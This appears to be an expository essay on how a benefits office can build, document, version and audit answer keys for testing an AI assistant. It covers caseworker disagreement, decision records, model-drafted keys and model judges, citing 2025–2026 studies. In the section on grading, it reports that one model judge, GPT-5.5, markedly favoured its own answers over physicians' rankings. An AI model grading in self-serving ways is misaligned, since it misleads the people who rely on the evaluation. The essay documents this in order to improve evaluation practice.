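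The office can keep the spread of judgments in the answer key. Suppose five caseworkers consider whether an ex-partner who shares the flat and sometimes covers the rent belongs to the household, and three say no. The key can record "three of five said no" instead of "no". The office can then score a system that gives probabilities on how close its probability for "no" is to 60%. For a system that gives only one answer, the office can report these cases separately.

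Finally, it can mark a case as undecidable on the information available, in which case the correct response is to say what is missing. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a test that gives models misleading information, includes "insufficient information" as an option in every question. Models told to use only information that applied to the question, and otherwise to abstain, chose the misleading answer about half as often, mainly because they abstained far more. Their accuracy also fell, even when they were given the right information. A test with an abstention option should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because otherwise a system could look safe just by abstaining often.

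How the office resolves disputed cases affects the assistant's score. Of the 20 disputed eligibility cases, suppose the third caseworker settles 12, finds two acceptable answers in five and marks three as undecidable. The assistant is right on 80 of the 92 cases with a single answer, gives an acceptable answer in four of the five and asks for the missing facts in one of the three, so it scores 85 out of 100, or 85%. If the office had dropped those eight cases, the score would have been 80 out of 92, or 87%. If the office had forced a single answer onto each, the assistant might have matched three of them and scored 83%.

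### One answer or the whole spread?

A benefits office has to decide each claim one way, even when qualified people disagree, and people in the same position should get the same decision. This is a strong argument for having one operational answer per case. For some purposes, it matters little whose answer is used. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports that when new assessors re-judged a 2019 TREC test, their disagreements with the original assessors didn't affect the ranking of search systems. But some models scored substantially worse on the new judgments, possibly because developers had fitted them to one group's reading of the questions.

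The case for preserving disagreement is that a single figure can conceal its extent. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined three tests in which people had rated computer code or descriptions of it. The usual practice is to pool each item's ratings into one value, such as the median, and treat that as correct, which the paper calls the "ground-truth illusion".

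In one of the tests, six volunteers rated 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change to their code) from 0 to 4. Their agreement on how well the messages explained the reason for the change, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69 overall, but only 0.40 on the half of the messages where at least two raters were two or more points apart. On every criterion in the three tests, more than a third of the items lacked firm agreement.

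Pooling can also make an AI model look better than people. On the most disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo's ratings agreed moderately with the pooled ones (0.41 to 0.45), while the human raters' agreement with one another was about zero. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place and used the remaining raters to pick out the disputed summaries, that person had a similar lead. If items are chosen because certain people disagreed on them, those people will necessarily agree poorly, and anyone else will look good by comparison. He and colleagues recommend reporting results by level of agreement, publishing the individual ratings and keeping human review for contested items.

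They studied only software tests, and nobody adjudicated the ratings, so some of the spread may be carelessness. Judging by the Enron emails, carelessness could account for a large part of the spread when people apply written rules. Rating how well a note explains itself leaves much more room for honest differences. Eligibility decisions are closer to the emails, so preserving every first answer as a legitimate opinion would preserve mistakes too. The answer key should keep only the differences that remain after someone has checked the file and the rules.

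The first answers are still useful for reporting. The assistant that scored 85% might have been right on 76 of the 80 cases where the caseworkers agreed from the start (95%) and on nine of the 20 where they didn't (45%). The office can't know in advance whether two caseworkers would agree on a new enquiry, but it can look at what the 20 cases have in common, such as irregular pay or a shared tenancy, and send similar enquiries to a person.

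## What should the record of each decision contain?

When the caseworkers have settled an answer, the office should store how they reached it as well as the answer itself. A good decision record lets a stranger check the answer, and lets the office find it again when something it depended on changes. Nine fields are enough:

| Field | Later question it answers |
|---|---|
| Source and chance of selection | Did someone really ask this, and how many other enquiries does it represent? |
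| Edits | Could a change to the enquiry have changed its answer? |
| Each first answer, with its reason | Did qualified people disagree, and about what? |
| Each decider's role and qualifications | Did this person have the authority to decide such a case, and any stake in the result? |
| Evidence, with version and passage | Do the facts and the rule support the answer? |
| Version of the labelling guidelines | Did everyone work from the same instructions? |
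| Dates | Which rules applied, and did the deciders write their answers independently? |
| Final ruling | How did the first answers become one recorded outcome? |
| Later changes | Is this still the answer, and which answer did earlier scores use? |

The edits field is useful even when a test's makers believe they changed nothing. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten people's real conversations to test AI companions. It describes the test messages as taken verbatim from the source, but the researchers had already rewritten every message in that source to replace identifying details, so "verbatim" refers to the rewritten text. A short note on each case, such as "names and places replaced", would prevent this misunderstanding.

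The evidence field should include the passage itself, copied out, because a link to official guidance leads to whatever the page contains today.

### One complete record

Suppose the office draws this invented enquiry, sent on 14 May: "Boiler's gone and I've got 38 left till the 28th. My sister might lend me something but she's short too. Can I get an emergency payment?" Its record, after a later change to the rules, looks like this:

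| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source and chance of selection | Web enquiry, 14 May. One of 100 drawn at random from 800 hardship enquiries. Chance 1 in 8, weight 8. |
| Edits | Name, address and reference number removed. Amounts and dates unchanged. |
| First answer, C-07 | 3 June, 10:20. Refuse. He has to ask his sister first, under paragraph 14. |
| First answer, C-12 | 3 June, 15:45. Approve. "Might lend" isn't help he can count on, so paragraph 14 doesn't apply. |
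| Deciders | C-07: authorised hardship caseworker, six years. C-12: same grade, neighbouring office, three years. S-02: senior caseworker, authorised to settle disputes. None has worked for the supplier. |
| Evidence | Bank statement of 14 May, balance 38. Hardship guidance, version 6, paragraph 14: "Applicants must first ask close family for help." |
| Labelling guidelines | Version 3 |
| Final ruling | S-02, 10 June. Refuse for now. Paragraph 14 requires him to ask, and he hasn't. A close call. |
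| Later changes | Version 7 of the guidance, in force from 1 July, deletes paragraph 14. Case reopened on 4 July with the enquiry date moved to 14 July. C-09 and C-15, new to the case, both approve. Key version 2: approve. |

The refusal was correct in May. Anyone who reads the record can see that the rules have changed since then and that the office's opinion of its caseworkers has not. If the answer key had contained only "refuse", it would have looked the same on 30 June and 1 July, and readers could not have seen the rule change.

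To find the other affected cases, an auditor searches the evidence field for paragraph 14 of version 6. Suppose the search finds 11 of the 100 hardship cases, so the office reopens only those. In seven, the senior caseworker refused a payment because of that paragraph. In the other four, the family had no money to lend and the office approved the payment. Those four answers will probably stand, but their reasons need replacing.

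This search works because version 7 removed a paragraph that earlier records cited. When a new version adds a condition, the facts in the record are more useful than the citations. If version 7 had also barred anyone who had received a hardship payment in the previous three months, no earlier record would cite that rule, so the auditor would have to check all 100 cases for previous payments.

The auditor can also search by other fields. If C-07 misread the overtime rule, the auditor can pull every case that C-07 decided on that rule. If version 2 of the labelling guidelines had a mistake, the auditor can pull the cases decided before version 3.

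### New versions of the key and new scores

The office should number each version of its answer key, keep the old versions, and include the key's version number with every score it publishes. How it updates a score depends on why the key changed.

If the recorded answer was wrong all along, the office should re-mark the assistant's old answers. Suppose the key gives the wrong bank holiday closing date in two of the 100 routine cases, and the assistant gave the right one both times. Each routine case represents 280 enquiries, so the correction adds 560 to the estimated 36,280 correct answers and raises measured accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1%. The office can do this without running the assistant again, as long as it stored the assistant's answers. It should also re-mark every other system it has tested, because scores from the old and new keys aren't comparable. Corrections can affect a large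 share of a test set. Epoch AI's update to FrontierMath, for example, corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

If the rules changed, the old score should be kept as a measure of how the assistant performed under the old rules. The office has to run the assistant again with the new guidance and the new enquiry dates. Suppose the assistant was right on 60 of the 100 hardship cases in May, including five of the seven refusals that have since become approvals. If it still follows version 6 in July, it will be right on 55. Overall accuracy will fall only from 90.7% to 90.6%, because each hardship case represents only eight enquiries. The office therefore needs to publish accuracy for each group as well as the total.

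The entry for each change should also include who asked for it, since a supplier will mostly challenge errors that lower its own assistant's score. If 18 of 20 corrections came from one supplier, the office should check a random sample of the remaining answers before it compares that supplier's assistant with a rival.

Confusion about versions can arise even within one publication. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a set of dialogues by professional script writers. The main text gives its size as 800 conversations, while a table in the appendix lists 53. The table may describe an earlier or smaller release, but it has no version number, so readers can't be sure.

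### Med Evidence Bench

Some test makers already keep detailed records of their evidence. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, present Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language medical test with 1,536 items and 6,411 scoring criteria. They linked each criterion that makes a medical claim to a versioned evidence record and to the span of source text that supports it. They then tested ten AI systems at three levels:

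| Level | Items | Criteria | What the system receives | Range of scores (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | 319 | A multiple-choice question about one recommendation | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardised scenarios | 852 | 3,100 | A clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | 2,992 | A complete laboratory report, with little background and no stated problem | 0.182–0.447 |

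An evidence record contains the source document's issuer, title, year and version, and the conditions under which its advice applies, such as the patient group, specimen type, unit and threshold. The documents come from a controlled collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks. Fourteen clinicians from seven hospitals built the test. Two set its scope, seven wrote the criteria, three verified the evidence, and two settled disputes. Clinicians with a direct conflict of interest did not take part in the final ruling on the criteria involved.

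For quality control, physicians submitted each case with its criteria and evidence to an AI agent. The agent split the criteria into separate claims, searched the collection, and checked units and calculations. It classified each criterion as verified, lacking enough evidence, or supported by evidence that didn't apply to the patient. The physicians reviewed every finding, revised the material, and resubmitted it until each criterion had complete and applicable evidence. The agent played no part in choosing which criteria entered the test.

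The check for applicability is especially worth copying. A guideline for adults doesn't support a conclusion about a child, even when quoted accurately. A caseworker might also cite a genuine paragraph about couples in a decision about two flatmates. Recording the passage and the conditions under which it applies would expose mistakes that a citation alone could hide.

A system's score is the share of available points it earns, with a heavy penalty for dangerous errors:

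score = points earned on items with no critical error / all available points

If a system earns seven of ten points on a case but treats a test that nobody ran as a real result, it gets no points for that case.

Systems scored almost perfectly on guideline questions but earned less than half the points on laboratory reports. The drop isn't a clean measure of how much harder the reports are because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the levels also differ in format, scoring and the information supplied. The scores for each stage of the laboratory cases help explain the drop. On average, systems earned 0.770 for spotting the relevant information, 0.392 for calculations, 0.165 for matching the case to evidence, 0.366 for applying the evidence, and 0.160 for recommendations. To earn the evidence-matching points, a system had to state the rule and name a source, most often a Chinese guideline,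 but the instructions asked only for an interpretation of the case. A system could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not naming a source.

The systems' ranking also changed between levels. OpenEvidence came first on the laboratory cases but seventh on the standardised scenarios. It was tested through its website, and most of the others through an API, so the comparison wasn't quite even.

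An AI model graded the open-ended answers. It agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgments about one system's responses to laboratory cases. Each physician's agreement with the other two averaged 92.3%. That average was only 80.2% on whether a response had applied the evidence correctly, so graders can disagree about whether an answer meets even a well-sourced criterion. Longer answers also scored higher, by about 0.058 per 1,000 extra characters.

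The test's patients and most of its guidelines are Chinese, so an answer based on equivalent international advice may have lost points. Each system answered each item only once, and no physicians took the test for comparison. The team should be able to use the links to find and re-audit every criterion that a revised guideline affects, but it hasn't yet tried this across successive versions.

Med Evidence Bench documents the grounds for its criteria much better than it documents who decided on them. Zhao and colleagues list no field for who wrote a criterion or whether a colleague objected, and they report no measure of agreement among the clinicians who wrote the criteria. If the seven clinicians split the work evenly, each wrote about 900 criteria, so one person's habits could affect a large part of the test. Outsiders also can't yet trace most criteria back to their evidence. The paper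 shows the full chain for two criteria, and its data statement offers an evaluation website with a leaderboard and a description of the test but doesn't mention the evidence records.

### A trail to questions that nobody asked

A test item can be fully traceable and still not be a real request. In *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for staff at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. It answers questions using logbooks, maintenance requests, technical documents and chat messages. To test it, they made APS-Bench, a set of 50 questions.

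They sampled a record from the facility's files, such as a logbook entry about a machine shutdown, and had GPT 5.4 write a question about it. They drew the correct answer from the same record and broke it into three to ten separate facts. The information saved with each item includes the prompt, the question, the verified answer, the identifiers of the source documents, and a digital fingerprint of the prompt template.

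Anyone with access to the files can use this trail to check that an answer follows from its source. But each question came from a document and a prompt rather than from a technician who needed the answer. Sainju and colleagues fixed the mix of question types in advance and kept a question only if a search could retrieve its source passage. They gave the model five real staff questions as examples.

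The assistant received about eight real questions a day during a two-month deployment, or roughly 480 in total, and a random sample of 50 would have represented what the staff ask. But somebody would have had to find the correct answers, which is harder than starting from a document that already contains them.

The difference could affect the results, because a question written from a logbook entry tends to reuse its words, which makes the entry easy to find. A keyword search recovered 63.8% of the essential facts and the full system 70.3%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Staff who don't know how a colleague described a fault might benefit more from the full system, but this test can't show whether they would. GPT 5.4 also writes the assistant's answers, and it scored highest of the ten models that Sainju and colleagues tried in that role. It may be the best of them, or it may have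 benefited from a test that it helped to write. Sainju and colleagues plan to check their measures against human judgment.

They did handle versions carefully, running the test on a frozen copy of the files. The facility's live index overwrites a document under the same identifier when someone updates it, so recording the identifier alone wouldn't preserve the text behind an answer.

### What published datasets usually report

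Most published datasets come with far less documentation. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger et al., 2020) audited papers that trained classifiers on tweets and found wide variation in whether they explained who had labelled the data and how.

A much larger audit covers research on language technology. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 labelling and rating tasks in 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers usually included basic facts, such as where the annotators came from (90.4% of tasks) and how many items they labelled (86.0%). Far fewer mentioned training (18.7%) or released the written guidelines (34.1%). Reporting has improved in most respects, but not all:

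| Reported in the paper | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidelines released | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Training for annotators | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Number of annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |

Studies that used people to judge AI output reported less about their annotation than studies that built datasets, although accuracy claims often depend on those judgments. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that covers annotation, but the audit found no substantial increase in reporting afterwards.

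An AI model extracted these figures from the papers. It matched a human-checked sample on 79.9% of entries, about as often as two people matched each other, so minor differences deserve little weight. The selection of papers also favours those whose titles or abstracts mention human annotation, which may make reporting look better than it is. A project may have provided training that its paper doesn't mention, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues acknowledge, and a reader can't tell whether it did.

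Tests of conversation seem to do worse. Subasic and colleagues compared UPHELD with 21 other entries, and only three of those included details of how their makers chose the writers or annotators. The comparison comes from an appendix table by the makers of a competing dataset and is not a systematic review.

### Datasheets and benchmark cards

Two kinds of summary document address part of this gap. One is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer a set of questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, and who will maintain it.

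A benchmark card mainly records what a test assumes about real use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a card with two parts. The test's designers fill in the first part once, answering questions such as who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the information needed, and what outcome the test measures. Anyone considering using a system then fills in the second part, noting whether each assumption holds in their own setting.

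Their worked example is a medical test by seven physicians with an average of 24 years' experience. Three wrote the questions and four reviewed them. In the second part of the card, the entry for the question writers' background is "No", because in real use patients write their own questions. Models identified conditions 95% of the time when given complete cases, compared with 34% when members of the public consulted them in conversation. Raman and colleagues attribute about half of that drop to differences in the questions and the form of the conversation.

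The benefits office should publish a card of this kind, since few readers will open 400 decision records. But a card describes the test set as a whole. Readers might learn from it that caseworkers used version 6 of the hardship guidance, but they would need the individual records to find out which 11 answers depended on paragraph 14.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of this information for high-risk systems. A system that a public authority uses to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits generally counts as high-risk, but an assistant that only gave out opening hours probably would not. Under Article 10, the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must also manage how they collect and label the data, keep track of where the data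 came from, and examine them for possible biases and gaps. An annex on technical documentation requires developers to describe their test data and keep test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so a supplier should confirm which date is in force.

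Article 10 doesn't expressly require a developer to record who decided each answer, or on what grounds. A supplier could describe its labelling procedure in general terms, have a manager sign the test report, and still be unable to explain the answer to a single enquiry. The US Food and Drug Administration is more specific in its guidance on software that helps radiologists detect disease, recommending that makers describe the clinicians who set the reference answers, their qualifications, and how the maker combined their readings. An office that buys an assistant can ask for full decision records in its contract, whatever the law requires.

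### Cost

Detailed records take time that a small office may not have. Suppose two caseworkers each spend half an hour on each of the 300 test cases that aren't routine, for a total of 300 hours. If writing down the reason and copying the relevant passage takes another five minutes per decision, that adds 50 hours.

The office could recover that time at the first rule change. Two caseworkers can re-decide the 11 cases that cite paragraph 14 in 11 hours. Without the citations, they might have to re-decide all 100 hardship cases, which would take 100 hours. Skimming the cases could set aside only the obvious ones, because an enquiry doesn't show which paragraph its answer depended on.

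Reconstructing a record later is expensive too, and unreliable. To build the human-checked sample for their audit, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had at least two people read each of 41 papers and fill in 26 categories for each labelling task. The work cost about €6,300, or €88 per task. Before conferring, the readers disagreed on about a fifth of the entries, mostly where the papers were vague.

Routine cases need much less. A clerk who checks a payment date can record the date, the payment log entry and their own identifier in a few seconds.

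### Protecting the people who decide

Caseworkers may worry that a permanent record of their mistakes will reach their managers, the supplier or an angry claimant. They may then give the answer they expect their colleagues to give, which would make the first answers much less useful.

The office can use pseudonyms such as C-07 and give the list of names to a custodian, who should work for neither the supplier nor the caseworkers' managers. Each person needs the same pseudonym throughout so that an auditor can find all the cases they decided. Without revealing names, the custodian can answer questions such as whether C-07 and C-12 trained together or whether either has since joined the supplier. The office should decide in advance when the custodian may disclose a name, for example in a fraud investigation.

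A pseudonym doesn't guarantee anonymity. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint a description of 14 annotators as an example of thorough reporting. It includes their ages, genders, languages and ethnic backgrounds. Only one identified as being from Flores, an Indonesian island, and a former colleague could probably work out who that was. If the office has only two hardship specialists, "authorised hardship caseworker, six years" identifies one of them to everybody in the building. The public version could use "more than two years" instead, and only auditors would have access to the full entry. Details such as age and ethnicity can matter when people judge whether a message is offensive, but the office has little reason to collect them for decisions under its income rules.

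### Reasons written afterwards

A recorded reason can be neater than the thinking that led to the decision. For example, C-07 might refuse a payment on instinct and then look for a paragraph that supports the refusal.

The office can at least stop people from rewriting their reasons once they know the outcome. Each caseworker should enter the answer and the reason together, and the software should lock both before showing the caseworker anyone else's. Behnam and colleagues applied the same principle to the AI models that labeled chat messages for RealCompanion. At each stage, the model wrote its decision and reason in a single step, and a later stage checked the result against the conversation. The team also kept the claims about users that a later audit rejected, so that others can examine the audit.

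Writing a decision and its reason at the same time doesn't prove that the reason led to the decision, whether the writer is a person or a model. For checking an answer key, though, whether the stated facts and cited passage support the answer matters more than how the caseworker reached it. If C-07 refused on instinct but paragraph 14 required a refusal, the answer was correct.

Stock phrases are harder to deal with. A caseworker who pastes "does not meet the criteria" into 40 records has filled in the field without giving a reason. The software can require a paragraph number and at least one fact from the file, and the senior caseworker can send back any entry that would apply equally to every other case.

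## How far can AI models supply or check the answers?

Caseworkers need hundreds of hours to settle the benefits office's test cases, while an AI model could answer them all in minutes. The office could have a model draft the answer key, look for mistakes in a key that people wrote, grade the assistant's written replies, or extend a few hundred human grades to the whole month's enquiries. In each case, how far the office can trust the result depends on what people decided without the model's help.

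### Drafting the key

Tsymboi and colleagues had an AI model, Kimi-K2.5, draft the recorded answers for two kinds of task in their test at T-Tech, classifying texts and extracting information from them. These tasks make up about 63% of the company's traffic. Annotators checked the drafts and accepted 97.7% of the classification answers and 85.2% of the extraction answers unchanged.

Those rates are high, but the annotators were validating and correcting drafts, and the paper reports no independently written human answers for comparison. An acceptance rate rises when the drafts are better, but also when reviewers miss more mistakes. If a model drafts 400 answers for the benefits office and gets 40 wrong, reviewers who catch every mistake accept 360 drafts, or 90%. Reviewers who catch only 24 mistakes accept 376 drafts, or 94%, and leave 16 wrong answers in the answer key.

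People do miss a model's mistakes when they see its answer first. On easy questions, the charity caseworkers who saw a chatbot's wrong suggestions did far worse than those who saw no suggestions. A caseworker's agreement with the model is much stronger evidence when the caseworker hasn't seen the model's answer, because the two answers then come from separate readings of the file.

The office can measure how careful its reviewers are by planting mistakes. It could take 20 past cases with settled answers, attach a wrong draft to each, and mix them in with the others. If the reviewers correct 12 of the 20, they catch about 60% of wrong drafts. If they also corrected 24 real drafts, the model probably got about 40 wrong (24 ÷ 0.6), and about 16 of those mistakes are still in the key. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 planted cases, and it assumes the planted mistakes are about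 as hard to spot as the real ones.

The choice of drafting model can also affect which systems score well. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tests whether models can produce a word from its definition, and its answer key lists the acceptable words for each item. When a model from a different family, Llama-3.1-70B, rebuilt the lists for about 300 English items, 61% were identical to the originals and another 28% contained all the original words plus others. For about 300 Chinese items, only 29% were identical, and marking against the new lists changed the result for between 17% and 26% of the answers originally scored as failures. On the English items, Llama models gained the most from the Llama-built key, probably because they phrase their answers the same way.

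Having a model draft answers is safest where the reviewer has to open the evidence anyway. For example, a clerk who compares a payment date with the payment log will check it properly whether a person or a model drafted it. For eligibility and hardship cases, the caseworkers should decide first, and the office can then use the model's answers to look for mistakes in the caseworkers' decisions.

### Looking for wrong answers

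Models have done well at checking answer keys. Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve models gave the same answer on 69 questions where the key gave a different one. Yue and Vance resolved 63 of these disputes and found that the key was wrong in all 63 and the models were right in 61. Even if the key turns out to be right on all six unresolved questions, it was wrong on 91% of the disputed ones.

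One of the 69 questions asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer key listed both as falling. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This follows from the definition of GDP, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports. Anyone can check this reasoning without having to trust the models.

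But the method would have missed 60% of the errors that an earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already corrected. The twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those 85 wrong keys. With the 29 newly found errors, at least 114 of the 5,406 keys in the comparison were wrong, or 2.1%. An auditor who relied on the flags alone would have estimated 1.2%.

Correcting only the flagged answers can make an accuracy figure less accurate. Suppose the assistant answers 360 of 400 cases correctly, or 90%, and 20 of the recorded answers are wrong. The assistant answers eight of those 20 correctly and repeats the key's mistake on the other 12, so it matches the key on 360 − 8 + 12 = 364 cases and scores 91%. Other models give the same answers on those 20 cases, so they flag only the eight. After the office corrects these, the assistant scores 372 out of 400, or 93%. The key has fewer errors,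 but the score is now three points too high instead of one.

Models can also be wrong when they all disagree with the answer key, because they share mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) used three fairly small models to examine MMStar, a test of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option against the key. But when two of the models were both wrong according to the key, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. The researchers therefore call the 134 questions candidates for human review. They don't report how many of the keys are wrong.

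The paper also describes a bug in an earlier version of its software, which sometimes filled in a model's answer from the answer key. Any office could make the same mistake. The bug hid most of the unanimous conflicts the audit was meant to find, and fixing it raised the number found elevenfold.

The share of flags that are justified depends on how accurate the key already is. Suppose a key of 1,000 answers contains 20 errors, and the models unanimously give the right answer to eight of those questions. If they also all give the same wrong answer on 1% of the other 980, they raise about ten false flags, and more than half of all flags are mistaken. Such shared errors could easily occur in a benefits office after a rule change, because models that learned the old income limit in training would all apply it and flag answers that correctly use the new one.

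Unanimity is an even weaker reason to accept an answer as correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight AI answers to each question in several medical tests. On three of the tests, all eight agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On a harder test of expert knowledge, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Some of those keys will have errors, but hardly enough to explain 79%. Showing the models contrary evidence helped a little. They abandoned 14% to 26.5% of their wrong unanimous answers, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of their right ones.

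Models often disagree on real requests. Lenz Research asked five leading models to judge claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform, on a five-point scale from true to false. On the 997 claims where all five gave a usable verdict, they failed to reach consensus on 63%. They agreed mostly on claims at either end of the scale. A rule that requires unanimous opposition will therefore rarely flag the borderline cases, where caseworkers also disagree most.

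The benefits office should still run such a check, since it costs little and finds real errors. A caseworker should decide each flagged case again before seeing what the models chose, and should also check a random sample of the unflagged ones. Models can also do more than vote. For example, OpenAI's agents ran the code while reviewing SWE-Bench Pro. The office could similarly ask the model which paragraph and which fact contradict the recorded answer, so that the caseworker can look them up.

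### Grading written answers

A program can check whether a multiple-choice answer matches the key, but checking whether a paragraph about hardship payments is correct takes judgment. Many developers give this job to a model judge, an AI model that grades other systems' answers.

Feng and colleagues tested three model judges on Real-POCQi, where physicians had compared pairs of answers to real clinical questions. Each judge saw the same pairs as the physicians, also without the systems' names. For each dimension, such as accuracy or completeness, the researchers compared the judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking, using Kendall's tau:

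tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Four systems form six pairs, or 30 pairs over the five dimensions. The last column below converts each average tau into a number of pairs, assuming no ties:

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
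| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| All three as a panel | −0.067 | 14 |

A judge that ordered pairs at random would get about 15 right. The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5, which the physicians had ranked last on every dimension, markedly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. All the judges also tended to report larger differences between systems than the physicians did.

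With so few systems, reversing a single pair lowers tau by a third of a point. The physicians' accuracy ratings practically tied Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude only 0.6 points ahead. A judge that ranked Gemini first would have lost that much tau over a difference the physicians couldn't establish. The near-tie doesn't explain GPT-5.5's result, because the physicians clearly placed GPT-5.5 last.

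*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) shows how far shared mistakes can limit a panel of models. Three models marked about 1,000 short answers, and the study compared their passes and fails with the reference marks. Individually, the models made 154, 159 and 169 errors, and combining their marks still left 156. All three made the same error on 89 answers, and they disagreed on 155. Even if a person settled every disagreement correctly, the 89 shared errors, about 9% of the answers, would remain because the models had agreed on them.

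### A judge that learned from physicians

A more favourable result comes from Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. They assembled 9,217 scores that physicians had given to written clinical answers in seven studies, and had several models mark the same answers using the original rubrics. They then trained a smaller model, which they call PrecepTron, on physicians' scores from between two and 46 cases per task. The table shows how often scores agreed:

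| Task | Physicians with each other | Best of three leading models with physicians | Did PrecepTron match the physicians' agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic cases (*NEJM* CPCs) | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) | Yes |
| *NEJM* Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Yes |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Yes |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | No |
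| Management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) | No |

The middle column overstates how well any single leading model did, because it shows the best result for each task, and the best model varied. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, but GPT-5 and Claude did so only 28% to 30% of the time. No model was consistently strict as a judge, either. Claude gave the published diagnostic cases an average of 71%, compared with the physicians' 88%, but scored the emergency cases higher than the physicians did. The office therefore couldn't correct a judge by adding the same number of points to every score.

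Training raised PrecepTron's agreement with physicians from 82% to 92% on the published diagnostic cases and from 46% to 61% on the landmark cases, where it had only 93 scored responses to two cases to learn from. Putting scored examples in the instructions worked less reliably, and lowered agreement on the *NEJM* Healer cases from 76% to 67%. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading.

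PrecepTron learned to imitate how particular physicians graded, which is not the same as learning to grade correctly. Buckley and colleagues mention that it gave full marks to a borderline diagnosis, and suggest that it may have picked up leniency from the physician whose grading it had learned.

Both studies find that leading models used without training often depart from physicians' judgments, but Buckley and colleagues' results look better, probably because of several differences in design. Their judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, whereas the Real-POCQi judges had to choose the better of two plausible answers, with no rubric or recorded answer and with the models' reasoning set to a minimum. Only PrecepTron had learned from the physicians it was meant to match. The physicians in Buckley and colleagues' study also agreed with one another fairly well on most tasks, which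 gave the judges a clearer standard to match. Finally, matching most of the physicians' individual scores is easier than ranking four similar systems correctly.

Tsymboi and colleagues' results support the first explanation. When their model judge compared two answers, its kappa with human annotators was 0.62. For classification and extraction, they gave it a recorded answer to check against, and kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.88. Part of that increase may come from asking whether an answer is correct rather than which of two is better. For open-ended tasks, they added a checklist, and kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.72, but the best way to use the checklist varied. Marking each item separately and then giving an overall verdict worked best for newly written content, but for summaries it was slightly worse than having no checklist.

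However, Feng and colleagues object that a rubric presupposes what makes an answer good, and an assistant could satisfy every item while giving advice that no caseworker would give. This is a fair objection to a rubric for general clinical advice, but it is weaker for a benefits decision, where the rules already settle much of what a correct answer must contain.

Findings about judges also go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Judges' preference for longer answers had weakened, but their preference for their own answers had grown. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in their three leading judges, so self-preference seems to depend on the model and the task. The office should choose a judge from a different developer than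 its assistant, and compare the judge with its own caseworkers again whenever it changes the judge or the instructions.

### Extending 400 grades to 40,000 enquiries

A model judge can grade every reply that the assistant sent in a month, which the caseworkers can't. Suppose it passes 92% of the 40,000. The office draws 400 of these enquiries at random, and caseworkers grade the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. On those 400, the judge passes 93% and the caseworkers pass 89%, so the judge is four points too generous. The office can subtract this error from the judge's overall figure:

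estimate = judge's rate on all + (people's rate on sample − judge's rate on sample) = 92% + (89% − 93%) = 88%

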